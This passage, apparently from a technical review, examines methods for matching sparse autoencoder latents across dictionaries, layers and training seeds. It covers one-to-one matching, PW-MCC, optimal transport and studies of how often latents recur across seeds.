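$$\lVert f_j\,d_j - f_i\,d_i \rVert^2 = f_j^2 + f_i^2 - 2 f_i f_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

Summing over all patches and dividing by the sum of $f_i^2$ gives the layer error:

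$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the activation similarity, and $r$ is the length of the match's activation list divided by the length of the original latent's list. The rule predicts a pass if this error is at most 0.25.

For a pair with $c = 0.96$, $\rho = 0.95$ and $r = 1$, the error is 0.18, and the rule predicts a pass. If the activation similarity falls to 0.8, the error rises to 0.46. A mismatch in strength can also cause a failure. With $c = \rho = 1$, the error is $(1 - r)^2$, which exceeds 0.25 if the match is less than half or more than one and a half times as strong.

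For given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is lowest at $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - c^2\rho^2$. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore has an error of at least $1 - 0.49 = 0.51$, even if its activations match perfectly and have the best possible scale, so it cannot meet the 0.25 bound at the edited layer. Meeting the bound requires $c\rho$ to be at least $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$, so the two directions can be at most 30 degrees apart. A pair outside that limit could still pass at the output if the difference between its directions had little effect on the later layers, but this rarely happened in Li's tests.

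On a further 500 images, each rule made the following number of wrong predictions out of 2,560. The first row is a baseline that always predicts the more common outcome.

| Prediction | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More common outcome | 316 | 1,045 | 777 |
| Cosine rule | 65 | 56 | 81 |
| Activation similarity alone | 41 | 57 | 45 |
| Layer rule | 42 | 27 | 28 |

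Activation similarity alone did better than the two weight cosines together in both DINOv2 settings and about as well in SigLIP. Li also fitted a threshold for activation similarity, equivalent to about 0.93. Adding direction and scale clearly helped in SigLIP and at layer 11 of DINOv2, but not at layer 6. Li devised the layer rule only after seeing the main results, but it also beat the cosine rule on a second sample of latents from the same SAEs.

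The layer rule works well because the later layers usually preserve agreement between contributions. However, two of the settings are easy cases because only one layer remains after the edit. With six layers remaining, the rank correlation between the layer error and the output error was 0.86, compared with 0.98 in the other two settings. Running the later layers also takes longer when more of them remain. In the six-layer case, Li measured 1.08 seconds per pair for the output test and 0.01 seconds for the layer rule, after an initial pass that both require.

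Li retested eight pairs for which the rule and the output test had consistently disagreed, using 250 new images. For one pair, at layer 11 of DINOv2, they still clearly disagreed, with a layer error of 0.18 and an output error of 0.45, so the choice of images did not explain that wrong prediction. The effects of the two latents differed in size by less than 10 per cent, so most of the output error came from differences in direction. The layer error implies a cosine of at least 0.91 between the two contributions, while the output error implies a causal similarity of about 0.8. The error was already 0.41 before the final normalisation, so normalisation was not the main cause.

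Wrongly accepting a bad match matters more than wrongly rejecting a good one, because a researcher might remove the latent's counterpart and expect the same effect as removing the latent. Li suggests screening pairs by layer error and running the output test on the pairs whose final effect matters.

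## From pairwise scores to a matching of whole dictionaries

A similarity measure produces a table of scores, with one row for each latent of dictionary A and one column for each latent of dictionary B. To compare whole dictionaries, researchers need a rule that turns the table into a list of pairs. Different rules can give different pairs from the same scores. Take this small table of decoder cosines:

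| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The common rules give these results:

| Rule | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Nearest partner, starting from A | $a_1$–$b_1$, $a_2$–$b_1$, $a_3$–$b_3$ |
| Nearest partner, starting from B | $b_1$–$a_1$, $b_2$–$a_1$, $b_3$–$a_3$ |
| Mutual nearest partners | $a_1$–$b_1$, $a_3$–$b_3$ |
| One-to-one matching | $a_1$–$b_2$, $a_2$–$b_1$, $a_3$–$b_3$ |
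| All pairs above 0.7 | $a_1$–$b_1$, $a_1$–$b_2$ |

### How the rules work

The nearest-partner rule takes the highest score in each row, which matches both $a_1$ and $a_2$ to $b_1$. Applied to columns instead, it matches both $b_1$ and $b_2$ to $a_1$. It gives every latent a partner, even $a_3$, whose best cosine is only 0.3.

Mutual nearest partners are pairs in which each latent is the other's best match. Keeping only these pairs prevents two latents from sharing a partner, but it does not exclude poor matches. The pair $a_3$–$b_3$ is kept because neither latent has a better match, so this rule still needs a minimum score.

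One-to-one matching selects the pairing with the highest total score, here $0.8 + 0.65 + 0.3 = 1.75$. Keeping the closest pair in the table, $a_1$–$b_1$, would leave $a_2$ with $b_2$ and lower the total to 1.6. The matching therefore pairs $a_1$ with its second-closest feature so that $a_2$ can have a closer match.

With $m$ latents in each dictionary there are $m!$ possible pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. It assigns a number $u_i$ to every row and a number $v_j$ to every column, such that $u_i + v_j$ is at least as large as the score in row $i$ and column $j$. A one-to-one pairing uses each row and column once, so its total score cannot exceed the sum of all these numbers. In the example, 0.7, 0.45 and 0.3 for the rows and 0.2, 0.1 and 0 for the columns satisfy the condition. They sum to 1.75, so no pairing can score higher than that. The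 algorithm adjusts the numbers until some pairing's total equals their sum. Its running time grows roughly with the cube of the dictionary size, while the score table grows with the square.

The last rule builds a graph by linking every pair whose score is above a threshold. At 0.7, $a_1$ is linked to both $b_1$ and $b_2$, as one would expect if $a_1$ had split. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 adds a link between $a_2$ and $b_1$, so all four latents now form one connected group, even though $a_2$ and $b_2$ have a cosine of only 0.4. Longer chains of links can place latents with almost nothing in common in the same group.

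Mutual matching can lose many correct pairs for a small gain in precision. *CHORUS* (2026), a method for decoding what people see from their brain activity, matched 200 items whose correct partners were known. One-to-one matching got an average of 147 right, or 73 per cent of its pairs. Mutual matching kept only 134 pairs, of which 78 per cent were right, so it found over a quarter fewer correct pairs. But every item there had a partner. SAE latents may have none, in which case a rule that can leave latents unmatched has a bigger advantage.

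### Summary numbers and double counting

Researchers usually reduce a matching to a single number. The mean maximum cosine averages the scores from the nearest-partner rule. In the example, it is 0.62 starting from A and 0.67 starting from B. Researchers can also report the share of latents whose partner scores above a threshold, such as the 30 per cent that Paulo and Belrose reported for two SAEs on Llama 3 8B. With a threshold of 0.7 and the nearest-partner rule, the share in the example is one third starting from A and two thirds starting from B.

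Song and colleagues propose the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which is the average score after one-to-one matching. For two dictionaries of $m$ latents it is

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{m} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lvert \cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)}) \rvert$$

where $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings. In the example it is $1.75/3$, or 0.58. The name comes from independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals, and can mislead, because PW-MCC compares decoder directions and not activations. It also ignores sign.

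PW-MCC gives the same result whichever dictionary you start from, and it avoids counting the same latent as a match several times, which can greatly inflate a mean maximum cosine. Suppose A and B have four latents each, all four latents of A have a cosine of 0.9 with $b_1$, and the other three latents of B are perpendicular to everything in A. The mean maximum cosine is 0.9 starting from A but 0.225 starting from B. PW-MCC is also 0.225, because only one latent of A can be paired with $b_1$.

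Double counting is acceptable when the question is whether B contains something close to each direction in A, and 0.9 is the right answer to that question. But 0.9 is badly wrong as a measure of how many latents the two dictionaries have in common.

PW-MCC requires dictionaries of equal size, but Song and colleagues also define a general version that divides by the size of the smaller dictionary. Under that definition, a dictionary of 768 latents and one of 98,304 would score a perfect 1 if the larger contained a copy of the smaller, regardless of its other 97,536 latents.

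Very different sets of matches can also have the same average. A PW-MCC of 0.58 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.58, or that 58 per cent of latents have an exact copy and the rest have matches with a cosine of zero. The share of pairs above a cosine threshold distinguishes these cases, so reporting both measures is useful.

Both averages also need a comparison with chance. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, reports a mean maximum cosine of 0.73 for a small model trained on arithmetic, 2.44 times the level for random dictionaries. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* calculates a separate random level for each measure. This is sensible because one-to-one matching, which doesn't let latents share a partner, has a lower chance level than a nearest-partner average using the same scores.

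### When the choice of rule matters

For two SAEs that differ only in seed, the choice of matching rule may matter little. Gerasimov and colleagues used the nearest-partner rule in a large study of seeds, partly because it takes much less computation, and checked it against one-to-one matching. Of the latents matched by either rule, 97.8 per cent were matched by both.

If two latents of A both have a cosine of at least $c$ with the same latent of B, their cosine with each other is at least $2c^2 - 1$. For $c = 0.95$ this bound is about 0.8, so two latents of A can both match the same latent of B this closely only if they are near-duplicates. For $c = 0.7$ the bound is slightly below zero, so even perpendicular latents can share a match. The rules should therefore agree when most matches are well above the threshold and neither dictionary has much redundancy.

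The overlap describes which latents have a match, but the rules could still assign different partners. In the example, $a_1$ is the only latent of A with a partner above 0.7 under both rules, but one rule pairs it with $b_1$ and the other with $b_2$. The choice of partner matters if a researcher wants to copy a label or an intervention from one dictionary to the other.

Any one-to-one rule fails between dictionaries of different widths because of splitting. In Bussmann and Leask's comparison of two GPT-2 dictionaries, 879 of the 1,536 latents in the larger one had a cosine above 0.7 with some latent of the smaller one, which had 768. A one-to-one matching would therefore leave at least 111 of those 879 latents without a partner, even though each has a close counterpart. In the base64 case, it would pair the general latent with one of its three narrower versions and leave the other two unmatched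 or paired with unrelated latents.

A threshold graph can represent a split, but it does not show how much of the original latent each part covers. Optimal transport can show how much each part covers.

### SAE Match and adjacent layers

Balagansky and colleagues used one-to-one matching to follow latents from one layer of Gemma 2 to the next. Their method, SAE Match, looks for the pairing with the smallest total squared distance between the weights of matched latents. For decoder directions, the squared distance is

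$$\lVert a_i - b_j \rVert^2 = \lVert a_i \rVert^2 + \lVert b_j \rVert^2 - 2\, a_i \cdot b_j$$

The squared lengths add up to the same total for every pairing, so the pairing with the smallest distance also has the largest sum of dot products. With unit vectors, this is ordinary one-to-one matching by cosine.

SAE Match also folds the activation thresholds into the weights, which multiplies each decoder direction by its latent's threshold and so changes the lengths. If $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ are the original thresholds of two latents, their folded decoder directions have the dot product

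$$\theta_i\,\theta_j \cos(a_i, b_j)$$

The matching now prioritizes latents with high thresholds and tends to pair them with each other. Suppose $a_1$ and $b_1$ in the example have a threshold of 3 and the others have a threshold of 1. The pairs $a_1$–$b_1$ and $a_2$–$b_2$ now total $8.1 + 0.4 = 8.5$, while $a_1$–$b_2$ and $a_2$–$b_1$ total only $2.4 + 1.95 = 4.35$. Folding therefore reverses the earlier result and matches the closest pair, $a_1$–$b_1$.

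The growth of activation vectors with depth, which Balagansky and colleagues use to explain why folding helps, cannot be the whole reason. Doubling every threshold in the later layer doubles the total for every pairing, so the best pairing stays the same. For decoder directions, folding can help only through differences between latents in the same layer. The full method also compares encoder rows and biases, so a uniform change in thresholds does alter the balance between encoder and decoder. But decoder directions alone worked about as well as the full set of weights, while encoder rows alone worked poorly.

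From about layer 10 onwards, the written descriptions of matched latents stayed similar for roughly five layers. Chaining the matchings of adjacent layers worked over short distances, but the results differed more from the direct matching as the distance grew.

The researchers also tested whether the matching could replace a layer of the model. They encoded the activation vector with one layer's SAE, reordered the feature activations to match the next layer's SAE, and decoded them with that SAE. From layer 10 onwards, skipping a layer this way worsened the model's predictions only slightly. But reconstructing the earlier layer with its own SAE and passing the result on, with no matching, did as well or better, which weakens this evidence for the matching. The test is easy to pass because the residual stream changes little between adjacent late layers.

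Part of the failure in early layers may come from the choice of SAEs. In the first five layers, the average number of active latents per token ranged from 59 to 141. Results improved when Balagansky and colleagues chose SAEs with more similar averages. They also acknowledge that some latents have no one-to-one match.

### Optimal transport between dictionaries

Optimal transport is a way to plan deliveries at the lowest cost. Given how much each warehouse holds, how much each shop needs and the cost of every route, it finds how much to send from each warehouse to each shop. A warehouse can supply several shops, and a shop can receive from several warehouses.

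Suvorikova and colleagues apply this to two dictionaries. Each latent has a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total mean squared activation, so a latent that is often strongly active counts for more than a rare, weak one. Let $p_i$ be the weights in A and $q_j$ the weights in B. A plan $T$ moves an amount $T_{ij}$ from latent $i$ to latent $j$, and the best plan minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, c_{ij}, \qquad c_{ij} = 2\,(1 - s_{ij})$$

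subject to

$$T_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j T_{ij} = p_i, \qquad \sum_i T_{ij} = q_j$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the chosen similarity. Moving weight between identical latents costs nothing.

To apply this to the table of cosines, suppose the latents of A have 60, 20 and 20 per cent of the weight, and those of B have 40, 40 and 20 per cent. The cheapest plan is:

| | $b_1$ (40%) | $b_2$ (40%) | $b_3$ (20%) |
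|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ (60%) | 20% | 40% | 0 |
| $a_2$ (20%) | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| $a_3$ (20%) | 0 | 0 | 20% |

A third of $a_1$'s weight goes to $b_1$ and two thirds to $b_2$, so the plan matches it to both of its close counterparts. All of $a_2$'s weight goes to $b_1$ but makes up only half of what $b_1$ receives. The average similarity of the moved weight is 0.69, which gives a cost of 0.62. If all six latents had equal weight, the lowest-cost plan would be the one-to-one matching.

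In practice, Suvorikova and colleagues add a penalty that favours spreading the weight more evenly. This makes the best plan unique and quick to compute, but it also sends a little weight along every route. As a result, the cost is above zero even when an SAE is compared with itself.

The plan handles a clean split well. Suppose three narrow latents each copy the parent's activation on a separate part of its tokens, and those parts contain 50, 30 and 20 per cent of its squared activation. The parent then sends them 50, 30 and 20 per cent of its weight. No other plan is possible within this group, because the three latents must receive exactly these weights.

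The plan also shows absorption. In the earlier example, a "starts with S" latent has 4 per cent of its squared activation on the word "short", and the "short" latent in a second dictionary has absorbed that part. Under the model that Suvorikova and colleagues use, the plan assigns 96 per cent of the general latent's weight to the second dictionary's "starts with S" latent and 4 per cent to the absorbing latent. It assigns all the weight of the first dictionary's separate "short" latent to the absorbing latent. The plan therefore shows how much has moved, whereas masked similarity gave the general latent a score of 1 with both candidates.

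These results hold when the plan includes only the latents in question. In a full dictionary, all the other latents can take some of the same weight, and the plan must assign every latent's weight even if that latent has no real counterpart. One can check for this by counting only the weight assigned to sufficiently similar partners.

A match between two latents can be lopsided. In TinyStories-1M, a very small language model trained on children's stories, two latents are both most active on "mom", "dad" and "my". On text about families, 98.75 per cent of the first latent's weight is matched to the second, but this makes up only 54.76 per cent of the second's weight. Most of the difference arises because the first latent has about 55 per cent as much weight as the second. A one-to-one rule would pair the two latents without showing that nearly half of the larger one corresponds to something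 else.

### The choice of text

A matching by activation depends on the text given to the model, unlike a matching by decoder direction. When activation matching uses optimal transport, the text affects both the similarities and the weights.

Suvorikova and colleagues measured this with five SAEs for TinyStories-1M that differed only in seed. They used 768 passages about animals and 768 about families, and based the costs on activation similarity. The average cost over the ten pairs of SAEs was 1.028 for animals and 1.054 for families. The difference of 0.026 had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.023 to 0.030, and the cost was higher for families in all ten pairs. The effect is still small, since the average similarity was 0.486 for animals and 0.473 for families.

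About 64 per cent of the difference came from the weights and 36 per cent from the similarities. So the SAEs disagreed more on family text mainly because poorly matched latents were more active there, and less because the same latents matched worse. When the words that defined the topics, such as the names of animals or relatives, were excluded, 78 per cent of the difference remained.

The result did not carry over to larger models. With ten seeds and 3,072 latents per SAE, the confidence intervals for the difference included zero in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M. The TinyStories-1M SAEs were also unusual in having only 64 latents for a 64-dimensional space. The size of the difference also depends on the spreading penalty. At the strongest setting, correcting for the score each SAE gets when compared with itself removed about three quarters of the difference.

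Individual matches can change considerably even when the total cost differs only slightly. In the small model, Suvorikova and colleagues ran 120 tests of whether the share of weight sent from one latent to another was the same for both topics, and found a difference in 91. A researcher who matches latents by activation should therefore use text similar to the text the matches will be applied to, or at least repeat the matching on a second kind of text.

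The weighting also affects which differences can be detected. The difference between topics was 15 standard errors from zero when latents were weighted by squared activation, but only 1.5 when they were weighted equally and 1.1 with one-to-one matching. Counting latents can therefore miss a change in how much the model uses them. These figures do not rank the methods, however, because each method measures a different quantity.

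### Transport within a pair of latents

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, use optimal transport differently, to measure the distance between two latents. They then match each latent to its nearest counterpart instead of using the transport plan to divide it among several, and two latents can share a counterpart.

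For each latent, they collect the tokens on which it is most active and weight them by activation strength. They represent each token by the model's activation vector at one chosen layer, so each latent becomes a cloud of weighted points. The distance between two latents is the smallest average distance the weight must move to turn one cloud into the other. Suppose two latents both have points at 0 and 10 on a line. One has weights of 75 and 25 per cent, and the other has weights of 50 and 50 per cent. A quarter of the weight must move 10 units, so the distance is 2.5. Unlike activation similarity, this distance can be small even when the two latents share no top tokens, provided they are active in similar contexts.

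Cao, Do and Thai compared their method with two that use decoder directions across layers. A language model judged whether written descriptions of the matched latents had the same meaning, with these success rates:

| Layers | Transport distance | Decoder cosine | SAE Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68% | 66% | 56% |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 59% | 20% | 17% |
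| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 34% | 10% | 7% |

The advantage is large for Gemma and small for GPT-2. One likely reason is that the GPT-2 SAEs reconstruct the residual stream, which carries much of its content from layer to layer, while the Gemma SAEs reconstruct what a single block adds to it. Two blocks can respond to the same thing but add different directions, so decoder cosine is a poor measure of whether their latents match. The test also somewhat favours the transport distance, because the descriptions come from the tokens that activate the latents, and the distance is computed from the same kind of information. When the researchers replaced latents with their matches and measured the model's prediction error, the three methods performed almost equally for adjacent layers of both models.

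Cao, Do and Thai also show that if each estimated distance is wrong by at most $\epsilon$, the nearest partner is correct whenever the runner-up is more than $2\epsilon$ further away. The same argument works for any similarity score, so the gap between the best and second-best partner is worth recording with every match. In the table of cosines, this gap is only 0.1 for $a_1$, even though its best cosine is 0.9.

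Descriptions and prediction error test a matching rule indirectly. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an anonymous 2026 benchmark, under review at the journal TMLR. It compares cosine and optimal-transport matching across seeds by removing latents and by substituting their matches.

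## What comparisons across training seeds have found

SAEs that differ only in their seed are trained on the same layer of the same model, so any difference between their dictionaries is due to the starting weights. Published match rates for such SAEs range from under 2 per cent to over 90 per cent. Much of this range comes from different definitions of a match, but SAE design and training length also matter.

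### The share of latents that two SAEs have in common

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of an MLP block in Pythia-160M. An MLP block is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. They trained every SAE on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Two of the SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents under the strict test, which requires both the encoder and decoder directions to match. The lower figure of 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B came from wider SAEs, with about 131,000 latents.

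Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42 per cent chance of a counterpart in each SAE, only $0.58^8$, or about 1 per cent, would have none. So some latents recur often while others hardly ever do, a difference that cannot be seen by comparing only two SAEs.

Many of the latents without a counterpart still had a clear meaning. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its cosine with its assigned partner was only 0.10, yet a language model given a description of the latent could predict with 86.5 per cent accuracy which passages activated it. On average, though, latents with more counterparts had better descriptions.

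Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained from different seeds overlapped less when they were wider or allowed more active latents per token, and more when they were trained for longer. They doubt that absorption is the main cause of the disagreement, because absorption increases with training while the dictionaries become more alike. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty overlapped more across seeds than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies found that over 90 per cent of latents recurred in GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs.

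### An average cosine of 0.80

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, report much better agreement in the same language model. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream at layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using 500 million tokens and three seeds. For TopK SAEs, the average cosine similarity between decoder vectors matched one-to-one across seeds (PW-MCC) was about 0.80.

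An average score of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80 per cent of latents matched. In one pair of TopK SAEs, 83 per cent of the matched latents had a cosine above 0.58. If that pair had the average score, between 48 and 83 per cent would pass Paulo and Belrose's decoder threshold of 0.7, and their encoder test would lower that share further.

Some of the disagreement is real, however. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, the average cosine was 0.72 for latents whose encoder and decoder matchings agreed and 0.33 for the rest, so the average over all latents was below 0.72. Their dictionaries were twice as wide as Song and colleagues' and were trained on activations from a different part of the model. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest PW-MCC, so their 0.80 reflects careful tuning and shouldn't be expected of an arbitrary SAE. But Paulo and Belrose trained on 16 times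 as many tokens, which would have favoured their SAEs.

Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. One possible reason is the treatment of dead latents, which are never active. Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries had many rarely active latents with poor matches, and PW-MCC gives these latents the same weight as common ones. Even in their TopK SAEs, the average cosine was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common.

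Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Suppose no two different combinations of at most $k$ active latents produce the same vector. If two dictionaries of $m$ directions with this property both reconstruct a rich enough set of vectors exactly, using at most $k$ directions each time, they must be the same up to order and scale. The theorem guarantees this for a suitable set of

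$$k \binom{m}{k}^2$$

vectors, which is 940,800 for 16 directions and $k = 3$. In an artificial test of that size, TopK SAEs needed only 50,000 vectors to reach an average cosine of 0.97 with the true directions. But SAEs for language models do not reconstruct exactly, and nobody can check whether the text is rich enough, so Song and colleagues treat the 0.80 as an empirical result, not a consequence of the theorem.

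### A reappearance rate for each latent

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent whose decoder cosine with it was at least 0.7. A latent's reappearance rate is this count divided by 95.

On average, latents reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. This test is easier to pass than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder and lets latents share a partner. About 52 per cent of latents were stable (they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs), and about 10 per cent were unstable (they reappeared in at most 5 per cent). The remaining 38 per cent must have reappeared in about 60 per cent of the other SAEs on average to give the overall figure of 75 per cent.

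Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents contribute more to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than unstable ones. They removed random sets of latents from the reconstruction, taking four times as many unstable latents as stable ones because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to both. Unstable latents also responded more to spelling. Among latents with good descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of descriptions for unstable latents and 11 per cent for stable ones.

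As a control, the researchers repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any latents were stable, although many still had descriptions that predicted their activations well. Stability in the trained model therefore depends on something the model has learned, and a good description alone does not show this.

### Sharing a plane but no direction

A latent can have no match in another dictionary even when both dictionaries represent the same part of the space. Suppose dictionary A has three directions in a plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and dictionary B has three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Activations cannot be negative, so a dictionary needs at least three directions to reconstruct every vector in the plane. Both dictionaries do this exactly, with at most two latents active at a time. But each direction in A is 60 degrees from the nearest directions in B, so its maximum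 cosine is 0.5 and no latent has a match at the 0.7 threshold.

If the activation vectors are spread evenly around the plane, dictionaries A and B have the same reconstruction error and average sparsity, because B is A rotated by 60 degrees. The starting weights determine whether training produces A, B or a rotation in between.

One can detect the shared plane by projecting B's directions onto the subspace that A's directions span. If $P_A$ is this projection and the columns of $X_B$ are B's directions, the share of their squared length that the projection keeps is

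$$\frac{\lVert P_A X_B \rVert^2}{\lVert X_B \rVert^2}$$

In the example it is 1, despite the low cosines.

Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial version with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the other 80 almost every time. The latents for the plane had a reappearance rate of about 0.25, but the subspaces they spanned were much more similar across seeds than random subspaces are.

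In GPT-2, the unstable latents of one SAE likewise occupied nearly the same subspace as those of another, and a classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked almost as well on a different SAE. However, this subspace has far more dimensions than a plane. By a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions effectively uses, the unstable latents occupied 59 to 65 per cent of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for equally large sets of stable latents.

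That makes overlap weaker evidence than it is in the artificial case. In a 768-dimensional space, a fixed 500-dimensional subspace contains, on average, 65 per cent of the squared length of a random direction. Two SAEs could also concentrate their less reproducible latents in the same region just because the activation vectors vary most there. The results are consistent with SAEs trained from different seeds dividing up a shared space differently, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not prove this for every unstable latent.

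### Crowded latents recur more often

Training many SAEs to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict stability from a single SAE. Their best predictor was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

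In one study, researchers trained three SAEs with 8,192 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M and called a latent stable if it had a match above 0.7 in both of the others. With 64 active latents per token, 64 per cent were stable. In random pairs of one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one was more crowded 82 per cent of the time, but more frequently active only 61 per cent of the time. Combining crowding with five other statistics correctly identified the stable latent 87 per cent of the time. These figures leave out latents that matched in only one of the other SAEs, which are probably the hardest to classify.

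Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because an isolated direction seemed like one that every SAE would have to find, while a crowded region would leave more freedom to choose different directions. Crowded latents might match more often simply because they have more candidates close enough to pass the threshold, so the researchers also compared activations. Matched latents had a median activation correlation of 0.90, while the second-best candidates had a median of at most 0.03. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions, so most of these matches are not just chance similarities in direction.

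This limits the shared-subspace explanation but does not rule it out. Crowding describes a latent's ten nearest neighbours, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues measured how many dimensions thousands of latents occupy together. Unstable latents could be spread thinly through a shared subspace and so have few close neighbours.

The predictor also transferred to other models. Trained on Pythia-70M, it did nearly as well on two larger Pythia models as predictors trained on those models. On GPT-2 it did worse than chance until Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's typical values. It then had a success rate of 77 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for a predictor trained on GPT-2.

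### Agreement from shared starting weights

Fel and co-workers proposed archetypal SAEs in 2025 as a more stable design. Each decoder direction is a weighted average of fixed reference points, which are the centres of clusters of activation vectors. A relaxed version lets directions move a limited distance from these averages. The resulting dictionaries agreed well across runs.

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) traces this agreement to the starting weights. Each decoder direction starts exactly at one of the reference points, and every run uses the same points, so the dictionaries are identical before training. Their agreement at the end may only mean that they have not moved far apart.

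Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting directions to separate the effect of the design from that of the starting point. The distances below are one minus the average cosine after one-to-one matching, so lower values mean closer agreement. The other columns give the share of variance that the SAE reconstructs.

| SAE and starting directions | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 variance | Pythia-160M distance | Pythia-160M variance |
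|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, cluster centres | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The ordinary SAE agreed more closely across runs than the archetypal one and reconstructed better. When archetypal SAEs instead started from different random directions in Pythia, the distance between runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, compared with a final distance of 0.17 for ordinary SAEs. The archetypal constraint therefore made independent runs converge more slowly. This experiment measured distance using each latent's nearest partner, so these values are not directly comparable with those in the table.

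Cosine similarity can also inflate agreement, because the cluster centres all include the mean of the activation vectors. The average cosine between different cluster centres was 0.36 in Pythia and 0.30 in DINOv2 before centring, and close to zero in both afterwards. Fel and co-workers describe a standardisation step that would have removed the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung could not find it in the public code. Their own results in the table use centred activations, so they do not depend on whether this criticism is right.

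The tests are small. The image experiment used only pictures of rabbits, the language experiment used one layer, and neither tried a range of settings. They show that the original comparison could not separate the effect of the design from the effect of the starting point, but they do not show that archetypal SAEs never help.

A high matching score can therefore come from shared starting weights in any collection of SAEs trained from one seed, including Gemma Scope. Measuring the score both before and after training is a way to check for this, and it takes little extra compute. If independent runs are converging, the score starts near the chance level and rises.

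Most studies of seeds don't test the effect of data order. Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each trained all their SAEs on the same data in the same order. Their match rates might be lower if the order varied as well as the seed.

### Four readings of a low match rate

A low match rate between independent runs has several possible explanations, which make different predictions:

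| Explanation | With longer training | With a narrower dictionary | Latents without a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has no canonical set of features | The match rate levels off below 1 | Disagreement remains | Are meaningful alternatives |
| The SAEs are undertrained | The match rate keeps rising | No particular change | Later move towards a shared direction |
| The dictionary is oversized | Disagreement remains | The match rate rises | Are surplus copies or variants |
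| The basis is ambiguous | Individual directions still vary | Depends on the subspace | Together span a recurring subspace |

Paulo and Belrose prefer the first explanation and see a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activation space rather than a list of the model's true features. The meaningful latents that appeared in only one of nine SAEs support this view. But the results from GPT-2 suggest that a large core of latents appears in nearly every run. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many SAEs and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. That training also made some latents less reproducible, so directions outside the core can still be useful.

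Undertraining explains part of the disagreement. Among the latents that Lim and colleagues could classify in their SAEs, the stable share rose from 15 per cent after 50 million tokens to 76 per cent after a billion. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, however, about 8 per cent of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens, and that share had levelled off.

Training length may also help explain why two studies of layer 3 of Pythia-70M got very different results. Jedryszek and Crook found that fewer than 10 per cent of latents had a decoder match above 0.7 in another SAE, whereas Lim and colleagues found that 64 per cent had a match in both of the other SAEs. Jedryszek and Crook's dictionaries were also twice as wide, which may account for some of the difference.

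In an artificial experiment by Song and colleagues, SAEs with 160 latents for 80 true features had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 with each other. Because the dictionaries were oversized, each SAE had several good versions of the same feature, and different runs learned different versions. The lower similarity between SAEs here does not mean that they failed to find the features.

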